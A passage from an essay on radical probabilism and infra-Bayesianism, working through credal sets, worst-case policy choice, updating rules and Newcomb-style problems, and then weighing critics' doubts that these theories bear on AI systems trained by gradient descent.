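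An orthodox Bayesian with a model of how often reviewers err could get the same numbers by conditioning on the reviewer's rejection. Virtual evidence is useful where nobody has such a model, but somebody still has to choose the ratio. *The Value of Uncertain Evidence* proves that an agent can never expect to be worse off for taking in free virtual evidence, assuming the agent can list the possible pieces of evidence beforehand and assign them probabilities. Shared mistakes are harder to handle. If the system counted two reviewers' rejections as independent, its probability would fall from 70% to 13%, even if both reviewers had misread the plan in the same way.

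The button shows why feedback on reasoning might matter. If waiting brings some real benefit, an agent based on logical induction may put off pressing the button forever while still believing that it will press it one day. No observation ever refutes this belief, because every day without a press is consistent with a press tomorrow. The agent's designers would want to tell it that its reasoning about the button was wrong. Demski counted this as an alignment problem in 2020 and left the method for giving such feedback to later work.

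## The case for infra-Bayesianism

Radical probabilism does not settle what an agent should believe about a world that is too complex for any of its hypotheses. Infra-Bayesianism is designed for this problem and uses deliberately incomplete hypotheses. Kosoy built it on imprecise probability, an older branch of decision theory, also used in mathematical economics, that uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment research, she said the main novelty was the link to reinforcement learning, where an agent must learn while acting.

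### Hypotheses that leave things open

Suppose an urn holds 100 red and black balls, and we know only that at most 25 are red. A Bayesian needs a single probability for drawing red, and a prior over the possible numbers of red balls still averages out to a single probability. An infra-Bayesian can keep the whole range from 0 to 1/4. That range is a simple credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, here 0 and 1/4. "Convex" means that it includes every weighted average of any two distributions in it. Convexity suits Knightian uncertainty, where the agent has no grounds to assign a single probability. If the agent can't rule out either of two distributions and has no view on which is likelier, it also can't rule out that a coin toss decided between them, which would give an average of the two.

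A credal set can also describe just one part of a world. For example, a hypothesis might say only that every second bit in an infinite sequence is 0. Its credal set contains every distribution that makes those bits 0 with certainty, whatever probabilities it gives the other bits, including distributions that no computer could calculate. If the agent averaged them into one distribution, it would again have a definite forecast for the other bits, and that forecast would have to be fairly simple for the agent to compute it. Kosoy therefore describes Bayesian agents as dogmatic, because all their hypotheses are computationally simple and so they are certain that the world is too.

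The coin with doubling runs shows how little such a description may contain. Its share of heads never settles, so a frequentist, who defines a probability as the limit of a frequency, can't assign heads a probability. One infra-Bayesian suggestion is to use the whole interval from 1/3 to 2/3, which the share keeps crossing. Unlike any fixed bias, the interval is true of the coin, but it doesn't help forecast the next toss.

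Once the agent acts, a hypothesis must also cover how the outcome depends on its policy. A law does this by assigning a credal set of possible histories to each policy. To construct a law, one can choose the environments it allows, work out the distribution over histories that each produces with a given policy, and take the smallest credal set that contains them all. The examples below are easier to follow with payoffs than with losses, so write U(π, μ) for the expected payoff of policy π in environment μ. The agent values π under the law Λ at

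W(π, Λ) = min U(π, μ),

where the minimum runs over every environment μ that Λ allows, and it picks the policy with the highest W. Murphy is the imagined adversary who chooses μ. He chooses an environment together with its probabilities, so if a law specifies a fair coin, he cannot make every toss go against the agent. The rule protects against the worst expected payoff and not against the worst piece of luck.

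### A bet against a predictor

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* compares a Bayesian, Bob, with an infra-Bayesian, Ingrid, in a betting game. There are two yes-no questions, A and B, whose answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. Omega, a powerful predictor, chooses which question to ask. The player can bet on yes, bet on no or decline. A correct bet pays $1.10 and a wrong one costs $1.

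Bob has a single distribution over the two answers and Omega's choice. Whichever question he hears, at least one of the two answers must have a probability of 1/2 or more, so a bet on that answer has an expected payoff of at least

1/2 × 1.10 − 1/2 × 1 = $0.05.

So Bob always bets. This holds for any distribution he could have, and it still holds after he has lost a thousand rounds and revised his beliefs, provided he assumes that his bet does not change the true answer. But Omega can foresee both the truth and Bob's bets. If Bob would bet on yes both times, Omega can choose the questions like this:

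| True answers (probability 1/4 each) | Omega asks | Bob's result |
|---|---|---|
| A yes, B yes | A | +$1.10 |
| A yes, B no | B | −$1.00 |
| A no, B yes | A | −$1.00 |
| A no, B no | A | −$1.00 |

Bob loses $0.475 a round on average. He would lose just as much with any other pair of answers, because both would be right only a quarter of the time, and the rest of the time Omega can ask a question he gets wrong.

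Ingrid's law fixes the probabilities of the answers but not Omega's choice. Her credal set includes the distribution in the table and a similar one for every other pair of bets, so the worst expected payoff from betting is −$0.475. Declining pays $0 under every distribution, so she declines.

Gelb calls this a Dutch book, though in a looser sense than the bookmaker's tickets for rain and the barometer, since Bob wins one round in four and is practically certain to lose only over many rounds. Bob could also avoid the loss by believing that his bets alter the true answers, but that would be a strange belief to need. Or he could toss a coin after hearing the question and bet accordingly, which would earn him 5 cents a round on average if Omega could not foresee the toss. Infra-Bayesians do not assume the agent has such a coin, because they treat its source of randomness as part of the environment,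 which may be biased or open to inspection by others. The example therefore counts against Bayesian agents only where somebody can predict everything they do, including the results of any attempt to randomize.

### Whether worst-case choice is paralysing

Ingrid's caution costs her money if Omega in fact chooses the questions at random. More generally, a person who always planned for the worst would have to consider having a stroke in the next few seconds. A reader of Appel and Kosoy's introduction raised that example and asked why anyone should choose policies this way. Kosoy replied that an infra-Bayesian agent has many laws and an ordinary prior over them. It ranks policies by

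V(π) = P(Λ₁) · W(π, Λ₁) + P(Λ₂) · W(π, Λ₂) + …

One of those laws can set an upper bound on the probability of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this law holds. The agent then assumes the worst only about matters that none of its laws describes.

Suppose Ingrid also has a law under which Omega picks the question by tossing a coin, and she gives that law probability w. Betting is then worth 0.05w − 0.475(1 − w), which is positive once w exceeds about 0.905. In a repeated game she can start with less confidence in that law, place a few bets and stop if she keeps losing. Appel gave the same answer when a reviewer asked about bits that another agent chooses with a slight bias towards 1. An agent with only the law of complete ignorance would never bet on those bits, but one that also has a more informative law would try a few bets.

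A law doesn't affect the agent's choice if its worst case is 0 whatever the agent does. If the agent assigns 5% probability to a law that allows anything, including a meteor strike, the worst case under that law is 0 for every action. A lever worth 0.75 under the other laws then scores 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.7125, and a lever worth 0.55 scores 0.5225, so the ranking stays the same.

Laws under which the agent can limit the damage are harder to dismiss. Another reader imagined that Murphy could do more harm the more energy was available, so the agent would want to burn energy to keep it from him. Appel answered that Murphy is only a name for the minimum in the equation, and that the agent weighs such a law against the others. For example, suppose burning the energy guarantees 0.5 under the hostile law, while acting normally guarantees 0. Under the ordinary law, burning is worth 0.2 and acting normally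 1. If the agent gives the hostile law a probability of 1%, acting normally scores 0.99 and burning about 0.20. Burning scores higher only if that probability is above about 62%.

These replies answer the charge of paralysis, but they depend heavily on the prior. An agent whose prior contains few informative laws would be as timid as the critics fear, and it may never learn that an option it avoids is safe. The laws must also be learnable. Appel contrasts two laws about a coin whose bias Murphy picks. Under the first, Murphy picks the bias once, at the start, and an agent can soon do well by counting heads. Under the second, he picks a new bias before every toss, so past tosses are no guide to future ones and no strategy helps. When Appel gave this example, he described the question of which laws allow learning as big and unstudied.

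Another reader asked how an agent can assign probabilities to laws if the truth lies outside its hypothesis class. Kosoy answered that although the complete truth lies outside the class, the class probably contains a law that is true of the world and still informative. One can imagine starting with an unusably complex prior over complete descriptions of the world, then replacing each description with a simpler law that it satisfies. The agent must assume that the world has some simple properties it can exploit, which is much weaker than assuming that the whole world is simple.

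### Updating without abandoning the plan

An agent that chose its entire policy at the start would never need to update. Ideally, a practical agent would work out its decisions as it goes and still act as it would have under the best initial plan. This property is called dynamic consistency, and Bayes' rule ensures it for a Bayesian agent. With a credal set, the natural method is to condition each distribution separately, but this can make the agent abandon a good plan.

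This example comes from Appel and Kosoy's introduction, with one payoff changed as a reader suggested. An agent sees a fair coin land and calls out "heads" or "tails". The law allows two environments, Copy and Reverse.

| Payoff | Coin heads, call heads | Coin heads, call tails | Coin tails, call heads | Coin tails, call tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reverse | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

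If the coin lands tails, the agent should call tails, which helps in Copy and makes no difference in Reverse. The agent must also plan what to call if the coin lands heads. Planning to call heads is worth 1 in Copy and 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.3 in Reverse, so its worst case is 0.3. Planning to call tails is worth 0.5 in Copy and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 in Reverse, so its worst case is 0.5, which makes it the better plan.

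When the coin lands heads, the agent conditions each distribution separately. Calling heads pays 1 in Copy and 0.1 in Reverse, with a worst case of 0.1. Calling tails pays 0 in Copy and 1 in Reverse, with a worst case of 0. The agent therefore calls heads, although it had planned to call tails and the plan already accounted for the coin landing heads. The agent had been willing to accept 0 in Copy because Copy would have paid well if the coin had landed tails, but conditioning on heads removed that payoff from the calculation.

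The repair is to keep it. For each distribution P in the set, the agent stores how probable P made the observation e, and a constant b(P) for what P promised if e did not happen. After seeing e, it values an action a at

min [P(e) · U(a | e, P) + b(P)], with b(P) = P(not e) · U(not e, P),

where the minimum runs over every P in the set. U(a | e, P) is the expected payoff of a under P given e, and U(not e, P) is the expected payoff in the branch that did not happen.

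| After the coin lands heads | P(e) | b(P) | Value of calling heads | Value of calling tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Reverse | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.3 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 |
| Worst case | | | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The agent calls tails, and the two worst-case values are the same as in the plan. Appel and Kosoy call the scaled distribution together with its constant an affine measure. The full theory uses sets of affine measures, called infradistributions, and rescales them after each update without changing the ranking of actions.

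In the coin example both environments made heads equally likely, so the scale P(e) made no difference. It matters when one distribution predicted the evidence much better than another. Suppose P gave the observation a probability of 50% and Q gave it 1%. Conditioning each distribution separately ignores the fact that the evidence favoured P. Scaling alone would be worse, because Q's values would all shrink to almost nothing and Q would nearly always be the worst case. Adding the constant corrects this. If the expected value in the other branch was 0.8 under both distributions, the total under Q lies between 0.792 and 0.802 whatever the agent does, while the total under P ranges from 0.4 to 0.9. The agent's decision then depends mostly on P, as it should.

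Bayes' rule needs only a prior and evidence, but the infra-Bayesian rule also needs the agent's utility function and what the agent would have done had things gone differently. The agent therefore cannot update its beliefs separately from its goals. adamShimi (2021), in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, notes that the rule does not solve the problem of computing payoffs in branches that never happened. That calculation is large for any realistic agent.

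The reader who changed the payoff also questioned why the agent should defer to its past self once it has seen the coin. Kosoy replied that one could ask the same about Bayes' rule. Learning theorists state their guarantees from the standpoint of the prior, so an algorithm built to meet those guarantees should stay consistent with the prior. But she said some kind of radical probabilism is called for when an agent has reason to trust its present reasoning more than its past reasoning, for example because it has since run some computations.

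### Newcomb's problem and its relatives

Supporters also value infra-Bayesianism for how it handles agents whose actions others can predict. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor called Omega offers an agent two boxes. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds $1 million if Omega predicted that the agent would take only box B, and is empty otherwise. Causal decision theory counts only an action's effects, and the choice can't change what is already in the boxes, so it recommends taking both. Evidential decision theory judges an action by the outcome one should expect after learning that the agent took it, so it recommends taking only box B. When Omega predicts correctly, agents who take only box B get $1 million and agents who take both get $1,000.

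Evidential decision theory does worse in a problem called XOR blackmail. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would do $1 million of damage. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict whether the owner will pay, demands $1,000 by letter. He writes only if there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner will not pay. Once the letter arrives, paying looks like evidence that the house has no termites, so evidential decision theory recommends it, even though the owner's policy has no effect on the termites. An owner who pays receives the letter 99% of the time and loses $10,990 on average, compared with $10,000 for an owner who refuses.

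In counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Agents who would pay gain $4,950 on average, yet once the coin has landed heads, both theories recommend keeping the $100. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, a later article in Gelb's series, works through all three problems, and the infra-Bayesian agent chooses the best policy in each.

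| | Causal | Evidential | Infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take only box B | Take only box B |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

To get this result in Newcomb's problem, the law lets Murphy choose Omega's prediction. That alone would favour taking both boxes, since the worst case for taking only box B is that it is empty. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a rule that gives the agent an infinite payoff, which they call Nirvana, if it ever acts against the prediction. Murphy chooses whatever is worst for the agent, so he never chooses a false prediction.

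| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted two boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Omega never errs, so the agent never receives an infinite payoff and its experience never contradicts the rule. Kosoy told AXRP that she first introduced the rule as an ad hoc device and later found a more natural form. A false prediction is a contradiction, so the set of distributions it allows is empty, and the minimum over an empty set is infinite. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* uses distributions whose probabilities may add up to less than 1, and treats the missing part as the probability of a contradiction.

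The constant from the update rule plays no part in Newcomb's problem, because the agent sees nothing before it chooses, but it is essential in counterfactual mugging. When the coin lands heads, paying $100 contributes −$50, because that branch has probability 1/2. The constant adds 1/2 × $10,000 = $5,000 for the tails branch, since Omega must have predicted payment, for a total of $4,950. Refusing is worth 0, because Omega must then have predicted a refusal and would have given nothing on tails. Without the constant, the agent would compare −$50 with 0 and refuse. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore differs from an evidential agent that gives false predictions zero probability. One reader had thought they were the same, and they do agree in Newcomb's problem.

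In the interview, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes" of this type, then narrowed the claim to a very large class of them. One exception is a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, in which Omega fills box B only if it predicts that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing box B full. The best policy is to leave box A behind when box B is full, which earns $1 million. But Murphy can choose the prediction that the agent would take both boxes. Box B is then empty, so the agent never faces a full one and nothing shows the prediction to be false. The agent therefore expects an empty box whatever its policy, and has no reason to prefer the best one.

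*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* calls the condition that fails here pseudocausality. A problem meets it if every inferior policy differs from the best one in at least one situation that the inferior policy can reach. When the condition holds, a theorem guarantees that an agent doing as well as possible under the law will also do as well as possible in the actual problem as it grows more patient.

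Adding some noise restores the right answer. Suppose Omega accidentally fills box B in 1% of the rounds in which it would have left it empty. If the agent takes only box B whenever that box is full, each accident exposes a false prediction. The chance that false predictions go 500 rounds without an accident is about 0.7%, so Murphy must predict correctly in most rounds. An agent can create similar noise by occasionally acting at random, as many learning algorithms already do. Kosoy found both this and an alternative that uses infinitely small probabilities a little hacky. She also suggested that pseudocausality might be a reasonable standard of fairness, since a problem that violates it penalizes the agent for what it would choose in situations that never arise.

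The results also assume that the agent meets the problem many times and that its prior contains the right law. They don't support worst-case reasoning in particular, either. A reviewer asked whether an agent that assumed the best case, with an infinitely bad payoff for false predictions, would behave the same way in Newcomb's problem, and Kosoy agreed that it would. She prefers the worst case because it yields guarantees. If the true environment satisfies one of the agent's laws, and the laws form a learnable class, a patient enough agent will get at least the payoff that law guarantees. Assuming the best case gives no comparable guarantee.

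A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* asked why not just keep Bayesian beliefs and adopt updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to follow the policy that looked best before it observed anything. The main reason given in reply was realizability. Kosoy adds that nobody had previously given updateless decision theory a complete mathematical definition. She regards puzzles involving the predictor Omega as a special case of the realizability problem, because an agent that Omega can predict cannot also have an exact model of Omega.

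### Why alignment might need such a theory

adamShimi sets out the premises behind the argument that alignment needs infra-Bayesianism. On his account, experiments alone cannot show that an AI system is safe, because some failures would be impossible to undo or even to notice in time. Showing that it is safe also requires a mathematical theory, and the best candidate is a theory of reinforcement learning. He thinks nearly all alignment researchers accept the claim about experiments, but that the claim about mathematics is a major source of disagreement.

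Anyone who accepts these premises needs theorems whose assumptions hold for the systems in question, and realizability fails in the cases that worry alignment researchers most. The limits on self-models and mutual prediction apply to any AI system that rewrites itself, designs a successor or deals with other such systems. A system that runs on physical hardware also has to allow for people or other programs altering its code. Kosoy told AXRP that human values add a further difficulty because people care about things in the world, not only their own inputs and outputs. She was then planning to extend infra-Bayesianism to agents that are part of the physical world, and this work became infra-Bayesian physicalism.

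A law lets a theorist prove something about such cases without describing the other party in full. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an infra-Bayesian agent secures the best payoff that anyone could guarantee against a perfect opponent. Kosoy calls this result trivial, since the agent already plans for an opponent who wants it to lose. For other non-cooperative games, she expected she could prove that infra-Bayesian agents end up playing only rationalizable strategies, meaning those that make sense against some opponent who also reasons sensibly. Unlike agents with reflective oracles, they would not need to agree on anything beforehand.

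These guarantees are only as strong as the laws behind them. If the agent's best law guarantees 0.6 in a world where a better-informed agent could get 0.9, the theorem guarantees only 0.6. The law that anything may happen is true of every world and guarantees nothing. The argument from non-realizability shows that alignment theorists should not assume a complete and correct hypothesis, but not that there are informative laws about the things that matter for safety, such as what a successor system will value or whether a user is being deceived. Somebody would have to find those laws and show that an agent can learn them.

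It also doesn't follow that sets of distributions and worst cases are the only remedy. Another option is minimax regret, under which an agent minimizes its largest possible regret. Kosoy answered that this reduces to the worst-case rule if hypotheses may depend on the utility function. She also mentioned an unpublished theorem that, under mild conditions, almost any guarantee one might want of an agent can take an infra-Bayesian form. That would make the framework a very general language for stating guarantees, but researchers would still have to choose which ones to aim for.

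The example of the two rules for labelling graphs raises a different objection, which is that a learner need not simulate something to learn about it. Kosoy replies that such cases are contrived, but this holds only if the hypothesis class is very broad. She argues that it has to be, because people build learning systems to handle what they don't know and what would take too long to program by hand.

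Someone else pointed out that the Solomonoff prior includes some hypotheses as hard to compute as the prior itself, so an agent's hypotheses need not all be simpler than the agent. Kosoy answered with a construction that works against any prior. For any forecaster, there is a sequence of bits that has a 1 wherever the forecaster gives 1 a probability below 1/2, and a 0 everywhere else. The forecaster gives each bit in this sequence a probability of at most 1/2, so it never does better than guessing, however long it learns. Generating the sequence takes only enough computing power to run the forecaster and reverse its predictions.

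The objection is right that useful learning does not require exact simulation, and a law is a formal way to learn without it. A Bayesian can often do this too. If every second bit were 0 and the rest followed Kosoy's construction, a Bayesian whose hypotheses treated the rest as random could still learn about the zeros. But it would go wrong if offered Bob's bet on the other bits, because it would always consider one answer at least as likely as the other and so would keep betting.

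## The case that neither framework bears on systems trained by gradient descent

Jeffrey's trader and the two bettors, Bob and Ingrid, hold hypotheses and probabilities that somebody could write down. Companies build their AI systems from neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. To train a network by gradient descent, developers repeatedly run it on examples, measure its error, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A language model first learns this way to predict the next piece of text, and further training rewards it for useful answers and actions. Nobody specifies a prior over worlds or a credal set at any stage. Critics therefore doubt that theorems about agents with priors and credal sets apply to the systems people worry about.

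### Ideal reasoners and trained networks

The general objection is slightly older than infra-Bayesianism. In *Against strong bayesianism*, Ngo (2020) accepts Bayesian statistics as a set of tools. He rejects the view that all good reasoning approximates a Bayesian ideal, and that studying this ideal therefore teaches us about minds that fall short of it.

His main example is Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which is a gigantic lookup table. If the table already holds the best action for every sequence of inputs that takes less than a million years to observe, Blockhead will act like a perfect superintelligence for a million years. But nobody would study it to learn how an AI system thinks, because it only looks things up. Ngo thinks Solomonoff induction has the same defect. An agent that uses the Solomonoff prior has to run every possible program, so it simulates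 every possible universe up to the moment of its latest observation. It never has to decide what to ignore, as a mind with limited time must. Such a mind may agree with the Solomonoff agent in the limit of unlimited computing power and still be a different kind of process.

Ngo then imagines Alice, who wants to become more like an ideal Bayesian, and Bob, a believer in Bayesianism. Alice proposes to ignore old evidence, since an ideal Bayesian has already drawn every conclusion from it. She also wants each of her hypotheses to describe the whole universe, her probabilities to be exact, and her evidence to be certain. Bob tells her that each of these would be silly for a human.

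Much of Alice's list consists of problems the two frameworks were designed to fix. Radical probabilism allows uncertain evidence and reconsidering old evidence, and infra-Bayesianism allows incomplete hypotheses and imprecise probabilities, so Demski and Kosoy could accept most of the dialogue. But the point about ideals still applies to their frameworks, and Ngo extends it, with less confidence, to logical induction in a footnote. A logical inductor weighs the bets of every efficient trading strategy against one another, and an infra-Bayesian agent with a broad prior minimizes over infinite sets of distributions. Neither process resembles a trained network any more than a list of all possible universes does.

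Readers of the essay replied that science and engineering often use unreachable limits. Nobody can build a Carnot engine, the ideal heat engine of thermodynamics, but engineers use it to work out how efficient a real engine could be. Programmers compare algorithms by their running times on ever larger inputs. Ngo admitted that he had no general rule for telling useful idealizations from useless ones. But he said that where no idealization has yet proved useful in practice, people easily overrate the best mathematics they have, because only proofs look like progress. He also disliked the phrase "boundedly rational" and compared using it to studying real animals as "boundedly sized" versions of an infinitely large one.

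One reader described a case where knowing the Bayesian ideal had helped at work. Under layers of old code, a large company's spelling and grammar checker turned out to multiply a prior by the evidence. Earlier programmers had fitted two exponents in the formula to data, and the reader could think of no good reason why they differed. Looking into it revealed that some of the test data had also been in the training data. Knowing the ideal helped here because the program had the form of Bayes' rule, and a trained network contains no such formula for an engineer to check.

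Matolcsi, who studied infra-Bayesianism for three and a half months and then wrote a mostly critical review for newcomers, uses chess to explain the hope behind Kosoy's programme. Nobody can predict the next move of Garry Kasparov, or of the chess program AlphaZero, by examining their neurons. But both roughly approximate minimax, which follows every line of play to its end and assumes the best replies. Since minimax provably never loses to the scholar's mate, a quick checkmate that catches beginners, we can expect that Kasparov and AlphaZero won't either. A theory of ideal agents might allow similar predictions about powerful AI systems.

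Matolcsi doubts that it will, because he doubts that the first dangerous systems will be close enough to any ideal. He expects the first transformative AI to be a jumble of heuristics, as Napoleon was, only more alien. Napoleon had goals, pursued them fairly consistently and sometimes changed his mind when he saw new evidence. Matolcsi asks whether understanding the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents better would have helped the British generals predict him, or helped his schoolteacher raise him to be a peaceful citizen.

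The chess comparison also depends on a known standard for measuring play, which alignment lacks. The rules of chess determine what minimax would do, and computers have solved endgames with few pieces, so one can check how closely a player matches minimax in those positions. No one has written down the laws against which to measure the regret of a language model acting on the internet, so no one can yet test whether such a model is "approximately infra-Bayesian".

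Kosoy's best reply is that her theory sets a standard and does not describe a mechanism. In the discussion under Matolcsi's review, she called infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning a desideratum, not a concrete algorithm. A regret bound concerns only what an agent does, so if a network's actions had low regret under every law in some useful class, the guarantee would hold even if nothing inside the network resembled a law. This answers the objection that networks contain no credal sets. The harder task is still to show that gradient descent produces a network that meets the standard, and proving that some ideal policy meets it does not help with that.

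Demski thinks training itself somewhat resembles Bayesian updating. He thinks of a base model (a language model before its later training) as something like a prior over circuits, the calculations the network could carry out, updated on the training data. On this view, training favours the circuits that predict the text well. He does not imagine that these circuits perform approximate logical induction. Even if his picture is right, this prior is over circuits and belongs to the training process, whereas the theorems concern an agent's own prior over worlds.

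Kosoy also hopes to explain networks directly. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, her funding proposal, lists a "compositional" theory of learning among her main lines of work. The theory would explain how a learner can get by with exponentially less data and computation by exploiting the way regularities in the world are built from simpler parts. She writes that it may account for how deep learning generalizes, or else lead to rival algorithms with strong guarantees. In an earlier discussion, she thought it more likely than not that researchers would have a pretty good theory of deep learning within a decade. Matolcsi favours such a theory but doubts that it would connect with ideal agents. He guesses that a successful mathematical theory of the human brain would not look like a theory of ideal agents either.

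UK AISI instead asks how training dynamics and inductive biases (a learner's built-in preferences among explanations that fit the data equally well) shape what a trained network does in new settings. A network may do well on its training loss and then act unsafely because the inputs have changed, an adversary has found the worst possible prompt, or the reward signal was wrong. Two of these concerns resemble infra-Bayesian ones, since they involve worst cases and situations nobody anticipated. But UK AISI studies the trained network from the outset, so any result would apply to it without a further argument about approximation.

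### Worlds that forgive mistakes

Even a network that closely approximated an ideal agent might not inherit its guarantees, because most of the theorems assume that there are no traps, meaning mistakes the agent can't recover from. Suppose a network departs from the ideal policy on one step in a thousand and loses that step's payoff each time. Over a long run, it loses about a thousandth of the possible payoff. But if each departure were fatal, its chance of surviving a thousand steps would be 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%.

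The assumption suits training better than deployment. Many training tasks reset after each episode. If nothing carries over between episodes, an agent with finitely many hypotheses can learn by trial and error. A deployed agent that deletes a customer's only backup or sends a confidential file to the wrong person can't undo the mistake. Zero regret in the limit is compatible with any finite number of such mistakes, even though the first may matter most to the people affected.

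Logical induction's guarantee has a similar gap. A betting strategy may still win a finite sum from the agent, and the theorem doesn't limit how long the agent's mistakes can continue.

Matolcsi considers traps the most serious shortcoming of AIXI as a realistic model of an agent. Under some priors, AIXI repeats one action for its whole life because it expects any other to kill it. Under others, it confidently tries everything and soon destroys itself. In 2023 he described Kosoy's plans for traps as unexplored ideas. The later funding proposal includes traps in her work on "metacognitive" agents, which reason about their own reasoning. According to the proposal, this extension of the theory can explain how such agents navigate traps, but that is still an aim.

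The objection is strong, but it also applies to other frameworks. In Hutter's example of heaven and hell, no learning rule can do well in both environments, so every theory of safe deployment must use knowledge from outside the agent's own trials. That knowledge might come from a human overseer, a record of past accidents or a simulator. The critics can fairly complain that neither framework offers much guidance on how to use it.

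### The exchange of April 2025

In April 2025, Demski listed his priorities for AI safety on LessWrong. One was to develop a safer kind of AI that leading companies could switch to when their present methods showed signs of misalignment. The possible routes ranged from small changes to today's generative AI to an entirely new theory. He placed scaling up infra-Bayesianism between these two and described it as "existing theory, totally groundbreaking implementation".

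Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI, replied that he knew roughly what such an implementation would look like if it had to compete with language models. It would change the loss function or optimizer used to train a model to act as an agent, or the software around the model, to make the model more conservative in unfamiliar situations. The theory would only partly justify the change.

Wyeth gave two reasons. First, pre-training already finds a network that predicts well by learning patterns from the text in front of it, and he could not see what infra-Bayesianism would add. Second, he doubted that learning results for environments without traps were relevant to building a safe language-model agent. If they are not, fewer of the theorems would carry over, and engineers would mostly borrow "some sort of pessimism about uncertainty". Wyeth said he meant this as something to keep in mind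 when choosing which parts of the theory to develop, not as a criticism of infra-Bayesianism.

Kosoy does not usually regard building a safer language-model agent as a viable route to aligned AI. Her best guess at a viable route is physicalist superimitation, a proposal based on infra-Bayesian physicalism, and she is less hopeful about an alternative, quantilized debate. More importantly, she wants to complete the theory of agents first, because only then could anyone be confident about which approach is promising. She declined to speculate in public about heuristic implementations of infra-Bayesianism because spreading the information might be dangerous.

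Wyeth accepted that reason but noted that the conversation could go no further. Kosoy's silence makes sense if a rough infra-Bayesian method would mainly give developers more capable agents. The silence also means that outsiders can't count any unpublished practical ideas in the framework's favour, and nobody can refute critics who say none exist.

Wyeth doubted that anyone could complete a theory of agents soon, or at all. Kosoy explained that by "complete" she meant what researchers have done with information theory, which engineers can use to design communication systems. She also made a comparison to complexity theory, which researchers can use to determine how hard a great many problems are, even though many of its main conjectures remain unproven. She conceded that "create" would have been a better word, and Wyeth agreed with all of this.

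Wyeth and Kosoy therefore disagreed less than it first appeared. Wyeth thinks alignment needs a more rigorous theory of agency and, like Kosoy, expects that trying to make language-model agents safer probably won't work. He claimed only that if infra-Bayesianism influences language models, it will do so as a heuristic. Kosoy offered no counterexample because she does not want to take that route.

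Demski did object to the claim itself and told Wyeth he lacked imagination. Developers now commonly reward a model for the outcome of a long chain of reasoning and actions. Demski likens this to model-free reinforcement learning, where an agent learns what to do without an explicit model of the consequences. He thought networks not far from present ones could work more like model-based learners, which predict what each action would lead to and then choose. People could then inspect the predictions separately from the choice. He called this very speculative. Wyeth answered that it would be very hard to make such a system catch up quickly with language models. He expected it to be bad for transparency by default, but allowed that some design inspired by infra-Bayesianism might be more transparent.

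One other participant in the discussion doubted that anyone could steer the industry to a very different kind of AI and keep it competitive. Another thought an unfinished theory still has value, because people could direct future AI systems to develop it instead of relying on the systems' own judgment about what to study. This argument weakens the complaint that the mathematics is years from use, but it would also justify unfinished work on almost any research agenda.

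### Matolcsi's doubts and Kosoy's answers

Kosoy's preferred route requires somebody to build powerful AI on principles that people understand. Matolcsi thinks opaque training will produce powerful AI first. He can easily imagine a shift away from deep learning, but he would be very surprised if its replacement were a tidy algorithm with a known prior. Kosoy does not claim that her theory can yet provide such an algorithm.

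He was also surprised by how little researchers had proved. The introductory posts described large problems and then gave pages of formulas, so he expected the theory to have solved much of what it described. He found mainly definitions, theory-building and conjectures. Researchers had proved very few attractive properties of infra-Bayesian agents that they could not also prove for AIXI. He thought the output was impressive for basically two people working for a few years on hard problems, but he saw little reason beyond Kosoy's hunch to think the direction especially promising. He advised newcomers to try the underlying questions in their own way before learning the formalism, and regretted not doing so himself.

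By his account, Kosoy agreed that there was no strong evidence yet and said she would be happy if someone found a better framework. She defended the method because she thinks working out the mathematics usually gets further than philosophical argument when understanding is so shallow. Petillo introduces her case similarly in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, saying that everyone can join a debate about whether an AI has "goals" or "understanding", but nobody can settle it while the words are so imprecise.

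A reader of Matolcsi's review asked whether an agent trained mostly in harmless conditions would do better as an ordinary Bayesian. Matolcsi expected Kosoy to answer that non-realizability makes a true Bayesian agent impossible. He suspected that an infra-Bayesian agent would also need infeasibly detailed laws to do well, so neither ideal could be achieved. He guessed that only the basic insight, that an agent updates on evidence roughly according to Bayes' rule, would help people understand how an AI thinks. Kosoy guessed that viewing real systems as approximate infra-Bayesian agents would still yield useful insights, but neither supported their guess with a worked example.

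Kosoy has kept to her order of priorities. Her posts of April and June 2025 announced papers on infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory and ambiguous online learning, and her October 2026 paper with Pathak is about how much computation robust bandits require. All three papers are on learning theory, and she has published no infra-Bayesian method for training language models.

In a later essay, *Why I’m not a Bayesian*, Ngo turned to objections from the philosophy of science and promised a follow-up on how to formalize an alternative. So even this critic does not think formal theories of reasoning are pointless.

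### Pessimism from other sources

Wyeth's prediction is more persuasive because engineers already have pessimistic methods that were developed without infra-Bayesianism. In 2018 Scott Fujimoto and colleagues trained two networks to estimate the value of each action and used the lower estimate, because a single network tends to be too optimistic. Their method takes the worst case over a set of two estimates without relying on a theory of Knightian uncertainty.

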